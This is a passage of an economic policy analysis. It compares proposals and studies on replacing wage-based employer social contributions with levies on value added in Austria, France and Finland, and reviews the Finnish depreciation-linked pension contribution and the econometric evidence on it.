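Most figures in the Austrian debate come from WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. Schratzenstaller and colleagues compare four of its studies, by Busch and colleagues in 1984, Breuss and colleagues in 1997, and Guger and colleagues in 2006 and 2008. All four used gross value added and calculated the revenue-neutral rate.

| Study | Employer charge replaced | Rate on wages | Rate on gross value added | Would pay less | Would pay more |
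|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busch and colleagues, 1984 | Pensions | 8.75% | 4.75% | Manufacturing, construction, transport, hotels and restaurants | Trade, mining, energy, property management |
| Breuss and colleagues, 1997 | Family fund | 4.5% | 2.5% | Manufacturing, trade, transport, services | Farming and forestry, energy, banking, insurance |
| Guger and colleagues, 2006 | Health | 3.65% | 2.6% (additive) or 1.8% (subtractive) | Manufacturing, construction, transport, trade, hotels and restaurants, most other services | Farming and forestry, energy, banking, insurance |
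| Guger and colleagues, 2008 | All social insurance contributions and payroll levies | 29.3% | 11.6% | Manufacturing, construction, transport, trade, hotels and restaurants, most other services | Farming and forestry, energy, banking, insurance |

Manufacturing gains and energy loses in every model, as in the West German calculations. Trade loses in the first study and gains in the later ones, perhaps because chains had replaced many self-employed shopkeepers, whose own earnings count as value added. Services gain in 2006 and 2008, except for services to other businesses.

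Breuss and colleagues estimated that a rate of 2.5 per cent would replace the family fund contribution, while Schwarz had estimated 3.2 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from Schwarz's exemptions, since exempting any group raises the rate for everyone else. This matters because farmers and the self-employed are among the levy's likely losers.

The 2008 study also examined a smaller reform, in which 3.6 per cent of value added would have replaced only the payroll levies, which take 8 per cent of wages and pay for family benefits, housing and local government. Subtracting this from the full reform shows that 8 per cent of value added would have replaced social insurance contributions of 21.3 per cent of wages. The wages subject to the payroll levies therefore equal about 45 per cent of value added (3.6 ÷ 8), but those subject to social insurance contributions equal only about 38 per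 cent (8 ÷ 21.3). Much of this difference is probably salary above the ceiling, which is exempt from social insurance contributions but not from the family fund contribution.

A levy on value added has no such ceiling, so the switch favours employers of people on low and middle wages. Schratzenstaller and colleagues consider this an advantage, because firms' demand for lower-paid workers tends to react more strongly to a change in costs.

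The overall effect on jobs may still have been small. In 1986 the economist Rossmann examined another pair of rates from the first study, 7.4 per cent of value added in place of 11.35 per cent of wages. He expected even this to change the relative cost of labour and capital only moderately. Schwarz had similarly hoped at best to slow the replacement of workers by machines.

### The extra 900 million euros and the power companies

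According to the 2008 study, a levy on value added would have raised an extra 900 million euros by 2005. If the charges on wages and the levy had each brought in 100 in 2000, wage growth would have taken revenue from the charges to 116 by 2005, and growth in value added would have taken revenue from the levy to 123, about 6 per cent more.

Employers would have had to pay those 900 million, so a switch that was neutral in 2000 would have become a tax increase within five years. Schwarz had been open about this in 1985, when he wrote that changing the system would hardly be worth the trouble unless the new levy brought in more, at least after some years. He called this "dynamic" neutrality.

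Like the French calculation for 1983, the figure assumes that the levy would not have changed how firms behaved. Schratzenstaller and colleagues caution against projecting such results into the future.

The second result concerns energy companies, whose charges would have risen from 6.8 to 11.6 per cent of their value added in 2005, cutting their operating surplus by about a third. One can reconstruct roughly what these companies looked like. They paid 29.3 per cent on their taxed wages, and this came to 6.8 per cent of value added, so taxed wages were only about 23 per cent of value added (6.8 ÷ 29.3). The increase of 4.8 was a third of the surplus, so the surplus was about 14 per cent. For every 100 euros of value added, that gives approximately:

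| | Charge on wages | Levy on gross value added |
|---|---|---|
| Taxed wages | 23 | 23 |
| Employer charges | 7 | 12 |
| Operating surplus | 14 | 10 |
| Everything else, mostly depreciation | 56 | 56 |
| Gross value added, with rounding | 100 | 100 |

More than half of the new base would have been something other than wages, charges or profit, mainly depreciation of power stations and networks. A power company would have lost a third of its surplus even if it had never replaced a worker with a machine. The estimate assumes unchanged electricity prices. If the companies could raise them, their customers would bear part of the contribution.

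### From gross to net value added

Leaving out depreciation would have spared the power companies most of this increase. If, for illustration, depreciation were half of value added in the energy sector and a fifth in the economy as a whole, the neutral rate would rise from 11.6 to 14.5 per cent (11.6 ÷ 0.8). Energy companies would pay it on only half of their gross value added, so their bill would be about 7.3 per cent of gross value added, close to the 6.8 per cent they already paid.

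Guger and colleagues also had a political reason for considering net value added. They wrote in 2008 that excluding depreciation could soften the emotional argument about a "machine tax". The proposals that supporters put forward in 2016 used net value added and were limited to the family fund, where part of the employers' contribution would move to the new base as a pilot. The ÖGB's programme and the tax reform commission of 2014 had already proposed a partial switch there. Supporters argued for small steps because the effects were hard to estimate.

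Supporters made the levy easier to defend by adopting a net base, but this weakened the original case for it. A net base excludes depreciation, so it does little to protect revenue when automation replaces wages with depreciation on machines.

The old name stayed in use under the new design too. Christian Kern, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted to pilot the levy in the family fund, but Weissenböck notes that even he alternated between *Wertschöpfungsabgabe* and *Maschinensteuer*. Kern lost the chancellorship after the 2017 election, and the pilot never took place.

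### What economists could not say in 2016

Schratzenstaller and colleagues reviewed the research during this revival and concluded that it was too limited for a final verdict on the levy. Nobody had shown that value added would be a more stable base or raise more revenue in the long run. They thought that testing this would require economic forecasts with several scenarios for how digital technology might change jobs and pay.

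They saw no sign yet of a massive loss of contributions. The number of insured jobs in Austria was not falling. But part-time work was spreading, and pay below the small-earnings threshold and above the contribution ceiling had grown much faster than the pay on which employers owe contributions. A government could reach some of that pay by lowering the threshold and raising the ceiling, without charging contributions on profits.

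It was unclear whether the contribution would raise or lower employment. One German simulation from 1985 predicted long-run harm to employment, while another from 2000 tended to find gains. The reviewers expected some gains at first, which lower investment could later cancel out. Resolving the question would require estimating how strongly Austrian firms react to each of these changes in cost.

Earlier studies also gave little attention to how the levy would affect rich and poor households. It falls mostly on the wealthy if owners of capital bear it, but more heavily on people with low incomes if firms pass it on in their prices. In that case it might burden them even more than VAT does, because the proposals contained no reduced rates for basic goods.

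The proposal raised two practical problems. Firms can shift profits between countries far more easily than wages, and multinational groups already do so. Small business owners already pay for their own social insurance out of profits, so they might need an allowance, which would shrink the contribution base.

The reviewers did agree with supporters that Austria taxed labour too heavily. But they thought that debating a single levy was too narrow, and wanted to discuss reforming the whole tax system, including paying for more of the welfare state from general taxes, as the Nordic countries do.

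### A lower payroll contribution instead

Austrian governments have since cut the family fund contribution but kept it based on wages. The rate fell from 4.5 per cent in 1985 to 3.7 per cent by 2026, and in July 2026 parliament decided to lower it to 2.7 per cent from 2028. The business group UNOS (2026) welcomed this as the largest cut in non-wage labour costs since the Second Republic began in 1945. Firms will save an average of 380 euros a year per employee, according to Heute's *Lohnkosten-Deal* (2026), which presents the measure from the point of view of the conservative ÖVP's business wing.

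The one-percentage-point cut is worth 2 billion euros and leaves the family fund about 600 million short. Under the agreement reported in APA-OTS's *Bund, Länder und Gemeinden einigten sich auf Modell zur Finanzierung der Lohnnebenkostensenkung* (2026), the federal government will cover two thirds of the gap, and the states and municipalities will cover the rest. The agreement applies only to 2028, so they will have to negotiate again for later years. At the ratio Breuss and colleagues found in 1997, a levy of a little over half a per cent of gross value added would have replaced the revenue from the whole percentage point.

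State Secretary Barbara Eibinger-Miedl promised that the fund's benefits would continue in full, but the accompanying budget law keeps many family benefits frozen, so inflation will reduce their value. The law also gradually raises low earners' unemployment insurance contributions, which shifts some of the cost of social insurance back onto wages.

Companies with high profits will also pay more, but through other taxes. APA-OTS's *Doppelbudget* (2026) lists a corporate tax rate of 24 per cent on profits from 1 million euros, a longer-running bank levy and temporary limits on depreciation in the electricity industry. The last two measures affect banks and power companies, which were also among the losers in the WIFO models.

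The ÖVP, the Social Democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS passed the law together. The SPÖ, the party of Dallinger and Kern, thus voted to cut a contribution that Kern had hoped to base on value added and that Dallinger might have moved to that base after pensions. Finance minister Markus Marterbauer called the cut an important structural reform that would noticeably reduce the burden on labour. The Greens supported the higher tax on profits but called the budget unjust, and the far-right FPÖ voted against every measure.

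Unions and employers still disagree about how much companies should pay, but in 2026 they were arguing about taxes other than the value-added contribution. In July the ÖGB (2026) criticised the budget for including no taxes on large fortunes and inheritances. In November the ÖGB (2026) backed a proposed EU levy of 0.05 per cent on the turnover of groups with annual sales above 750 million euros, which would affect just over 100 companies in Austria. The money would go to the EU budget, not to social insurance. When Marterbauer signalled in Brussels that he was open to such levies, the Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026), objected that Europe needed to become more competitive and that businesses should not have to pay for a political compromise.

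## France: the value-added contribution examined and refused

French officials rejected a value-added contribution in the early 1980s and returned to it a decade later, when unemployment was high. In 1994 a working group of the state, unions and employers had economists simulate ways of replacing 3 points of employers' payroll contributions. Edmond Malinvaud writes in his report for the Conseil d'analyse économique that higher taxes on company profits or household income did best in the simulations, adding about 100,000 jobs after ten years. But the models assumed that firms don't change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change, so they left out the effect that supporters of a value-added contribution were relying on.

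### Chadelat's proposal

In June 1997 Jean-François Chadelat, an inspector general of social affairs, gave the government a report that recommended basing employers' contributions on value added. He considered a wider base desirable and inevitable, according to the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi (2006), an advisory council on employment that includes unions and employers. He would have exempted public administrations, associations, household employers, farms and firms with value added below 3 million francs (about 457,000 euros). He also wanted to phase the levy in slowly, noting that governments had taken fourteen years to remove the ceilings on social security contributions.

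Chadelat also suggested a compromise, known as modulation, in which firms would go on paying contributions on wages but at a rate that depended on their value added. In the simplest version, the ordinary contribution is multiplied by

(firm's value added ÷ firm's wages) ÷ (industry's value added ÷ industry's wages)

A firm with wages of 50 and value added of 90 has a ratio of value added to wages of 1.8. If the ratio for its industry is 1.5, the firm pays 1.2 times the ordinary contribution. At an ordinary rate of 20 per cent, its bill rises from 10 to 12.

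The firm's wages cancel out of this calculation, so its bill of 12 is 13.3 per cent of its value added, the same rate that every other firm in the industry pays. This version was therefore a value-added contribution with a separate revenue-neutral rate for each industry. It was politically attractive because it prevented transfers between industries. But as Malinvaud objected in his report for the Conseil d'analyse économique, it also removed most of the job gains that would have come from making labour-intensive goods relatively cheaper.

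Chadelat had two other versions. One compared each firm with the national average and kept the multiplier within limits, such as 0.8 to 1.2. The other compared a firm with its own position a year earlier. Malinvaud thought the second version would encourage firms to push down their ratio of value added to wages year after year, and would make tax inspections much harder.

This caution surprised him. He wrote that if the government believed in the new base, it should introduce it quickly and simply; otherwise, it should avoid starting a process that would end in complicated rules full of concessions to pressure groups.

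### Why Malinvaud expected fewer jobs

Prime Minister Lionel Jospin asked Malinvaud in April 1998 to study the economics of the change. Malinvaud compared four ways of paying for a cut in employers' contributions worth 3 per cent of labour costs. A value-added contribution would need a rate of about 2 per cent. Alternatively, VAT or the CSG, a general levy on household income, would have to rise by about 2 percentage points, or corporation tax by nearly 20.

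Malinvaud first worked out how much cheaper labour would become. Wages are about two thirds of value added, so most of the new contribution falls on labour again. Labour costs drop by 3 per cent and then rise by 2, for a net fall of 1 per cent, while capital becomes 2 per cent more expensive. With VAT, employers initially keep the full 3 per cent, but he expected competition to force their pre-tax prices down by about 2 per cent. Labour again becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the prices firms receive.

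He then assumed that firms would eventually want 1 per cent more workers under either VAT or the value-added contribution. With VAT, this is partly because production costs less and some firms expand. With the value-added contribution, an average firm's total costs stay the same, but it has a stronger reason to use workers instead of machines.

More hiring pushes up wages, however, which discourages some of the hiring. In Malinvaud's model, every 1 per cent of extra employment raises real wages by 1 per cent. With VAT, the long-run gain in employment is therefore only 0.5 per cent, or about 70,000 jobs, half of them within five years. He expected much the same from the CSG.

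The value-added contribution could match this only if the return on capital fell as wages rose. In Malinvaud's example, the contribution would raise a real interest rate of 7 per cent to an effective 7.14 per cent for firms. To keep total costs constant, the effective rate would have to fall gradually to 7.07 per cent. He thought this unrealistic because French firms raise money on world markets, where lenders can refuse a lower return. If the cost of capital stays at 7.14 per cent, higher wages raise total costs, and firms lose sales and cut jobs.

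His formula for the long-run gain was

job gain = initial increase in jobs firms want ÷ (1 + jobs lost when wages rise)

Both terms are percentages, and the second is the loss from a 1 per cent rise in wages. For VAT he used 1 ÷ (1 + 1), which gives 0.5 per cent. For the value-added contribution he used 1 ÷ (1 + 3), which gives 0.25 per cent. A milder assumption gave 0.33 per cent. The gains from the value-added contribution correspond to roughly 35,000 to 47,000 jobs.

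This comparison is less solid than it looks. The 1 and the 3 measure the same thing, namely how strongly firms cut employment when wages rise and the cost of capital stays put. Malinvaud got 1 for VAT by assuming that weak demand prevented three quarters of firms from expanding, and 3 for the value-added contribution by assuming that it held back none of them. Putting the same figure into both of his calculations gives different results:

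| Jobs lost when wages rise by 1% | Long-run job gain with VAT | Long-run job gain with a value-added contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.38% | 0.63% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 0.75% | 0.25% |

VAT creates more jobs only if the response is greater than 1. Malinvaud preferred a value of 1, at which the two create the same number of jobs. The econometric studies he cited centred on about 0.6, but he thought they did not settle the question because each held different things constant. His conclusion may still be right for an economy where most firms could sell more by lowering their prices, but his figures do not establish it for France in 1998.

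He had other objections that did not depend on this calculation. French companies' gross margin in 1996 was about 35 per cent of value added. He divided it into 15 points for depreciation, 15 for the ordinary return on capital and about 5 for pure profit, which is what remains after paying for capital. His model covered only the ordinary return, but a levy on gross value added would also tax depreciation, which he objected to, and pure profit, which rewards innovators for taking risks. He called taxing pure profit a gamble because no one could estimate how many innovators would give up or move abroad.

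Malinvaud preferred to make existing cuts in contributions on low wages permanent. He estimated that the cuts would create about 500,000 jobs in the long run, while the VAT needed to pay for them would eliminate about 40,000. The gain is so much larger because the minimum wage keeps low pay above what the market would set, so extra demand for low-paid workers does not push up their wages, which would cancel the saving.

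### Replies to Malinvaud

The Conseil d'analyse économique published two comments with the report. In one, André Gauron of the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, partly defended the value-added contribution. He thought firms would treat it as an operating cost rather than a tax on profit. He considered it fair to tax the wear on machines because a tax on wages is, in a sense, a tax on the wear on people. He also argued that more expensive capital would lead firms to make better use of the equipment they already had.

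Gauron wanted to make the switch in one step so that firms would pass the saving on in their prices. Yearly increases in contributions would be capped, perhaps at 10 to 20 per cent, for energy companies and other firms that lost out. He thought value added was best suited to funding unemployment insurance, because firms with high value added and few staff would contribute more. He preferred the CSG for health care and family benefits.

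He was also sceptical of Malinvaud's alternative. Restaurants and hotels had received large cuts in contributions from 1995, yet their price increases had hardly slowed relative to general inflation. This suggested to him that owners had kept much of the saving.

The economist Jean Pisani-Ferry ruled out the value-added contribution. He argued that if investors can get a given return anywhere in the world, French workers and landowners end up paying a tax on capital in France, and the country is poorer overall. He expected the coming monetary union to make capital even more mobile by removing exchange-rate risk.

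### The options of 2006

President Jacques Chirac reopened the question in a New Year speech on 5 January 2006. He wanted employers to pay contributions on a base that was fairer and better for employment, and proposed studying a partial move to value added. A group of officials drew up options, and in May the prime minister asked the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi and the Conseil d'analyse économique for their opinions.

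The officials considered replacing only 2.1 points of contributions. Relief for low-paid jobs had already cut the employer's basic social security contribution at the minimum wage to 2.1 points, excluding accident insurance. A larger cut could have gone only to better-paid jobs, which would have reduced the advantage for low-paid ones. The officials calculated that reducing that advantage would destroy more jobs than any of the new levies could create.

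In *Note sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations employeurs*, Aghion and Cohen put the yield of 2 points of employer contributions on wages at 8.6 billion euros. A levy of 0.91 per cent on gross value added would have raised the same amount. These figures imply that the firms concerned had value added of about 945 billion euros and paid wages of about 430 billion.

Besides social VAT, the officials compared four ways of raising the money from employers:

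| Option | What employers would pay on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Value-added contribution | Gross or net value added | Taxes investment; legal risk |
| Modulated contribution | Wages, at a higher rate if the firm's wage share is low | Wage shares vary widely between firms and from year to year |
| Employment-to-activity coefficient | Turnover minus pay | Taxes the same goods several times |
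| Wider employer contribution | Wages, exempt forms of pay such as profit-sharing, and pre-tax profit | Close to a rise in corporation tax |

The employment-to-activity coefficient came closest to the popular idea of making firms pay for doing without workers, because it exempted pay completely. But about three quarters of its base was goods and services that firms buy from each other. Suppose a miller pays 40 in wages and sells flour for 100 to a baker, who pays 60 in wages and sells bread for 200. The miller is charged on 60 and the baker on 140, a total of 200. If they merged and kept making bread the same way, turnover would be 200 and wages 100, so they would be charged on only 100. The employment council rejected the coefficient because it would have brought back the kind of repeated taxation that France had introduced VAT to remove.

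Modulation had more support in the council because it kept the existing contributions and fitted easily with the relief for low-paid jobs. The council asked the finance ministry how much firms' wage shares varied. They differed greatly, even within an industry. In a given year, more than half of the firms that survived from 1997 to 2003 had a wage share change of over 5 percentage points, and more than a quarter had one of over 10.

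The ministry also found that changes in a firm's wage share were unrelated to changes in its employment. This is a serious problem for any levy meant to penalise firms for replacing workers, because a firm's wage share can fall when it sells more or pays less for materials, and can rise even as it cuts jobs if its sales have collapsed.

### What the models predicted

According to the officials' short-run model, replacing 2.1 points of payroll contributions with a levy on gross value added would create 28,000 jobs and lower investment by 0.3 per cent, with no effect on GDP. A levy on net value added would create 19,000 jobs. Malinvaud equated 70,000 jobs with half a per cent of employment, so 28,000 jobs would be about 0.2 per cent.

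In their long-run model, the job gain disappeared and only the harm to investment remained. The model assumed that investors get the same return whatever France does. Firms therefore pass a capital tax on to workers as lower pay, as they do a labour tax, but they also invest less. Malinvaud's model had kept a small job gain because he assumed that unemployment would still be high enough after ten years for firms to hire more without wage rises absorbing the whole saving.

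Under the value-added contribution, construction, makers of capital goods, and services to households and businesses would gain, while food processing, consumer goods, energy and finance would lose. Aghion and Cohen add hotels and restaurants to the winners, and warn that makers of electronic components would lose, although they already suffered under the local business tax. Large firms would tend to lose and small and medium-sized ones to gain. The officials estimated that about a quarter of firms would pay more, including at least a tenth of those in every industry.

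The employment council distrusted these last figures because the sample contained very few very small firms, and thought the true share of losers was probably much higher. The officials had considered exempting small firms or giving them a simpler calculation, and planned to leave out businesses run by a self-employed owner. The value-added contribution could have covered holding companies and other firms without employees, which paid no existing contributions.

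### The opinions of July 2006

The employment council was very sceptical of the value-added contribution in its opinion of 20 July. It accepted that the idea suited the aim of making labour cheaper, but thought the effect on jobs too weak to justify the problems. The contribution could discourage investment and drive firms abroad. Multinationals could also shift value added to other countries on paper, a possibility the simulations had left out. Firms would also have to file an extra annual return.

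The French tax also faced a legal risk, because the European Court of Justice was examining a similar Italian tax and a ruling against it would have blocked the French one. The court upheld the Italian tax that October.

A week later, *Avis du CAE sur le projet d'élargissement de l'assiette des cotisations sociales* (de Boissieu and Guesnerie, 2006) gave the view of the Conseil d'analyse économique. Most of the members who submitted written comments were sceptical of the reform, which one summed up as a lot of effort for little result. They agreed almost unanimously that any levy on value added should exclude depreciation.

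A net levy raised another objection. It would tax capital mainly through profit, so switching to it would have roughly the same effect as cutting payroll contributions and raising corporation tax. De Boissieu and Guesnerie asked why the government should invent a complicated tax to do this when it could change two existing rates. They pointed out that France's corporation tax was already above the European average and that other countries were cutting theirs. Some members would have accepted a temporary increase anyway, but others firmly opposed one.

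Aghion and Cohen questioned whether there was a problem to solve. Labour's share of value added was 58 per cent in 2004, the same as in 1993. They doubted that such an uncertain benefit was worth so much political effort. The stable labour share was a strong argument against reform in 2006, but that argument would weaken if the share began to fall.

Supporters could reply that the simulations, like the West German ones, tested only a small reform. The employment council itself said the government should look at all branches of social insurance. De Boissieu and Guesnerie also thought the long-run models were crude, but they believed the short-run results made the options look better than they were.

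One member of the Conseil d'analyse économique thought taxing machines might do less damage than the models predicted, if firms responded by investing more in software, research and other intangible capital, and if such capital works well with skilled staff. Another commentator thought the models underestimated the harm, because investment also benefits the rest of the economy.

Most employers' representatives on the employment council favoured social VAT. Most unions had reservations or opposed it because it would raise prices for poorer households. The government did not proceed with the value-added contribution, and employers went on paying social security contributions on wages.

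### The value-added tax on business that France did adopt

Four years later, in 2010, France introduced a levy on value added, but to finance local government instead of social insurance. The *cotisation sur la valeur ajoutée des entreprises* (CVAE) replaced part of the old local business tax, which had fallen mainly on equipment and buildings. The government wanted to encourage investment by taxing machinery less. Critics had called the earlier proposal to base social contributions on value added instead of wages a tax on machines, but the CVAE was intended to lower taxes for firms with a lot of machines.

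The CVAE's top rate was 1.5 per cent, well above the 0.91 per cent under discussion in 2006. Firms with turnover below 500,000 euros paid nothing, and above that the rate rose gradually to its maximum at 50 million. Depreciation was generally not deductible, so the CVAE had the gross base that economists had almost unanimously rejected, yet tax offices collected it for years. This weakens the claim that such a levy was impractical, though it shows little about the effect on investment, since the CVAE replaced a tax that fell more heavily on equipment.

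From 2020 governments opposed the CVAE, arguing that firms had to pay it even when they made no profit. They also argued that French taxes on production were much higher than in neighbouring countries, which put industry in particular at a disadvantage. Parliament halved the top rate to 0.75 per cent in 2021 and again to 0.375 per cent in 2023, and compensated local authorities with a share of VAT revenue.

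The CVAE was supposed to end in 2024, but the state needed the money. Parliament postponed its abolition first to 2027 and then, in the 2025 budget law, to 2030. That law set the top rate at 0.28 per cent for 2026 and 2027, 0.19 per cent for 2028 and 0.09 per cent for 2029.

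## Finland: employer contributions that rose with depreciation, 1973 to 2009

From April 1973, the rate Finnish employers contributed towards the national pension depended on their depreciation, so firms with a lot of machinery and buildings paid a higher percentage of their wage bill. The national pension is a basic pension for people who have earned little or no pension from work. Employers had been paying this contribution for 33 years when French officials discussed, in 2006, the roughly similar idea of making a firm's contribution rate depend on how much labour it used.

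The government needed money for a reform of pensions and housing benefits. It raised the employer contribution rate for capital-intensive firms and left it unchanged for many small businesses, according to *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju 2026). Unlike most of the West German and Austrian plans, the Finnish scheme was meant from the start to raise extra money. The national pension also suited such a charge because its benefits do not depend on contributions.

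### The three classes

Two Finnish Government bills from 2009 contain the final rules. *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle työnantajan kansaneläkemaksun alentamista koskevaksi väliaikaiseksi lainsäädännöksi* cut the contribution temporarily, and *Hallituksen esitys Eduskunnalle työnantajan kansaneläkemaksun poistamista koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* then abolished it.

| Class | Annual depreciation | Rate on wages, start of 2009 | Private employers, November 2008 |
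|---|---|---|---|
| I | At most 50,500 euros, or under 10% of wages | 0.801% | About 93% of all firms |
| II | Above 50,500 euros and 10% to 30% of wages | 3.001% | About 2,650 firms |
| III | Above 50,500 euros and over 30% of wages | 3.901% | About 5,150 firms |

The limit in euros was originally set in marks, at 20,000 in 1973, and reached 300,000 marks in 1988. Governments then left it unchanged for more than twenty years, apart from converting it to euros, so inflation brought smaller firms into the upper contribution classes. They also suspended the link to depreciation from January 1992 to June 1993.

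The government expected the contribution to raise 1,091 million euros in 2009. Most of this had little to do with machines, because class I firms and public employers paid too. The extra charge on capital-intensive firms was worth about 286 million euros a year. That is what classes II and III would still have owed in 2010 after the government cut every rate by 0.801 percentage points, the full class I rate. This was about 40 per cent of private employers' payments and a little over a tenth of the cost of national pensions.

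The contribution paid for 54 per cent of national pensions in 1989 but only about 30 per cent at the start of 2009. Governments kept cutting the rates and paid for improvements to the pension out of the state budget. Class I firms gained most from the cuts. Class III firms paid 2.5 percentage points more than class I firms in 1996 and 3.1 points more from March 2002, so the link to depreciation grew stronger even as the contribution shrank.

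### The jump at a threshold

A firm with 1 million euros in wages and 299,000 euros in depreciation is in class II and pays 30,010 euros a year in employer contributions. If its depreciation were 301,000 euros, it would be in class III and pay 39,010 euros.

Benzarti and Harju (2020) report in *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production* that Finnish firms could write off up to 25 per cent of the value of machinery each year. A machine costing 8,000 euros could therefore produce the extra 2,000 euros of depreciation and add 9,000 euros to the firm's annual contribution. A simple 3 per cent charge on depreciation would have added 60 euros.

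The step from class I to class II was larger. When the same firm's depreciation rose from 99,000 to 101,000 euros, its charge rose from 8,010 to 30,010 euros.

A firm just above a percentage limit could get back under it by paying more in wages. If the firm with depreciation of 301,000 euros raises its wages to 1,004,000, its depreciation drops below 30 per cent of wages and its contribution falls to 30,130. It saves almost 8,900 euros in contributions by paying 4,000 more in wages. Only firms very close to a limit could do this, and the saving was delayed because the authorities used old tax data. A firm's class in 2006, for instance, depended on its figures for 2004.

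### Why the revenue still depended on wages

The bigger flaw was that depreciation only set the rate, while the charge still fell on wages. Hiring someone for 40,000 euros a year added about 320 euros to the contribution in class I and 1,560 in class III. The firms with the most machines thus paid the most for each extra worker, while a firm that paid no wages owed nothing, however many machines it had.

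This made the contribution a poor protection against automation, as a firm that gradually replaces its staff shows:

| Stage | Wages (euros) | Depreciation (euros) | Class | Contribution (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | I | 8,010 |
| Some jobs replaced | 700,000 | 250,000 | III | 27,307 |
| Most jobs replaced | 400,000 | 450,000 | III | 15,604 |
| No employees left | 0 | 700,000 | None | 0 |

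A firm's contribution rises when it moves into a higher class, but once it is in the highest class, its contribution falls in line with its wages. The simplest French proposal for modulated rates avoided this because wages cancelled out of its formula. Depreciation also counts only what a firm owns, so renting a machine would not have moved a firm into a higher class. The same would apply to renting software today.

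### Firms on either side of the limit

The 50,500-euro limit meant that similar firms paid different rates, which gave economists a comparison that the German, Austrian and French debates had lacked. Benzarti and Harju compared firms on either side of the limit from 1996 to 2009. They left out firms whose depreciation was below 10 per cent of wages, because the limit made no difference to them. For the rest, the contribution rate jumped by an average of 2.6 percentage points at the limit.

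Many firms kept their depreciation just below the limit, which made the firms closest to it unrepresentative. Benzarti and Harju therefore used a donut-hole regression discontinuity design, which dropped those firms and estimated the difference at the limit from firms further away on each side. As a check, they repeated the calculation for 2010 to 2015, when the limit no longer existed, and found no significant differences in jobs, pay or investment.

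While the limit was in force, firms above it had 8.9 per cent fewer employees and invested 13.9 per cent less than firms below it. Pay per employee was the same in both groups, which suggests that firms bore the charge rather than passing it on in lower wages. The job losses were concentrated among the low-skilled. Firms above the limit had about 21 per cent fewer manual and routine workers, while the number of senior staff was, if anything, slightly higher.

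This result provides little evidence about the value-added contributions proposed elsewhere, although it looks damaging because supporters of a machine tax wanted to protect routine workers in particular. The Finnish contribution made labour more expensive in capital-intensive firms, whereas a switch to value added would make it cheaper in most firms. Labour costs were also lower relative to assets above the limit, so the higher rate may even have encouraged some firms to replace workers with capital. Benzarti and Harju think a shortage of cash partly hid this effect, because firms with a higher bill had less money for both hiring and investment.

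Employment fell by about 3.4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in labour costs, a larger effect than the 0.6 to 3 per cent at issue in the French dispute over Malinvaud's model. One reason may be that Finnish firms above the limit could lose business to competitors below it, which would not happen if every firm's costs rose.

The estimates are also not fully consistent with each other. With 9 per cent fewer employees on unchanged pay, labour costs should be about 9 per cent lower, but Benzarti and Harju estimate a fall of 17.5 per cent.

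### Firms that stopped growing

Jysmä, working with the same two economists, later argued that the limit had a slower and wider effect. A firm that avoids growing this year starts next year from a smaller base, and over decades this leaves a country with fewer large firms. They estimate that 18 per cent of firms that would have grown past the limit held back, and that there were about 18 per cent fewer firms above it than there would otherwise have been. The shortage extended to firms whose depreciation was eight times the limit.

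The evidence for this is fairly strong. A prediction of how firms would be distributed by size without the limit, based only on data from 2005 to 2007, closely matches the actual distribution in 2011 to 2013, after the repeal.

Their estimates of how much the affected firms grew are less certain. An ordinary comparison of firms above and below the limit, before and after the repeal, shows almost no change in employment. Jysmä and colleagues argue that this is misleading. After the repeal, firms that had held back moved above the limit. They were smaller than the firms already there, so they lowered the average and hid the growth. To correct for this, the economists use

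effect = ordinary estimate + share of firms that had held back × earlier size gap between firms above and below the limit

For employment, measured in logarithms, this gives approximately 0.011 + 0.129 × 0.81 ≈ 0.12, or growth of about 12 per cent.

| | Effect of the higher rate (Benzarti and Harju) | Effect of the repeal, ordinary estimate (Jysmä and colleagues) | Effect of the repeal, corrected (Jysmä and colleagues) |
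|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | −9% | +1% | +12% |
| Pay per employee | None | None | +3% |
| Investment or capital stock | −14% (investment) | −5% (capital stock) | +10% (capital stock) |

Nearly all of the estimated growth in employment comes from the correction, which assumes that the firms that held back were like the average firm below the limit. If they were larger than average, as one might expect of firms about to cross the limit, the correction is too big. Jysmä and colleagues reply that the mix of firms below the limit changed little after the repeal. When they leave out firms close to the limit, the estimated effect on employment is only slightly smaller.

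The two studies also disagree about pay. The first finds no effect, while the second finds that pay rose by roughly as much as the contribution fell, but cautions against reading this as a measure of who bore the charge. Routine workers' share of the workforce fell slightly after the repeal, although it would be expected to recover if the higher rate's main effect had been to put them out of work.

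Both studies suggest that firms actually stayed smaller rather than just adjusting their accounts. Firms could claim less depreciation for tax than they showed in their accounts, but the clustering below the limit looks much the same in both sets of figures, and auditors checked the accounts of most firms. Jysmä and colleagues found little sign that firms had split up, rented equipment or outsourced work to stay below the limit. Neither study measures what firms did around the 10 and 30 per cent limits.

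Jysmä and colleagues also calculate that the repeal raised labour costs across the economy by about 5 per cent, and that the growth brought in 2.3 times as much tax as the state gave up. These figures seem too high. The government's estimates for the April 2009 cut imply private-sector wages of about 52 billion euros a year. Five per cent of that is 2.6 billion, about nine times the 286 million that private employers saved through the repeal in 2010. Effects that had built up since 1973 could explain part of the difference. The result also depends on the same correction, and with the ordinary estimate the extra tax is only 0.1 times the revenue lost.

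### The repeal of 2010

In January 2009, during the financial crisis, the government included abolishing the contribution in a stimulus package. It cut every rate by 0.801 percentage points from April, which left class I firms paying nothing, and parliament abolished the remaining contributions from January 2010. Among private employers, only those in classes II and III gained from this second step, saving about 124 million and 162 million euros respectively in 2010.

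The government argued that the classes had made investment more expensive, because buying equipment could move a firm into a higher class. It expected private investment to fall by about 10 per cent in 2009 and hoped the repeal would encourage firms to invest. The finance ministry estimated that abolishing the whole contribution would support about 10,000 jobs over several years, mostly by preventing layoffs. Abolition would cost about 1.1 billion euros a year before any gain from other taxes, or roughly 110,000 euros a year for each job.

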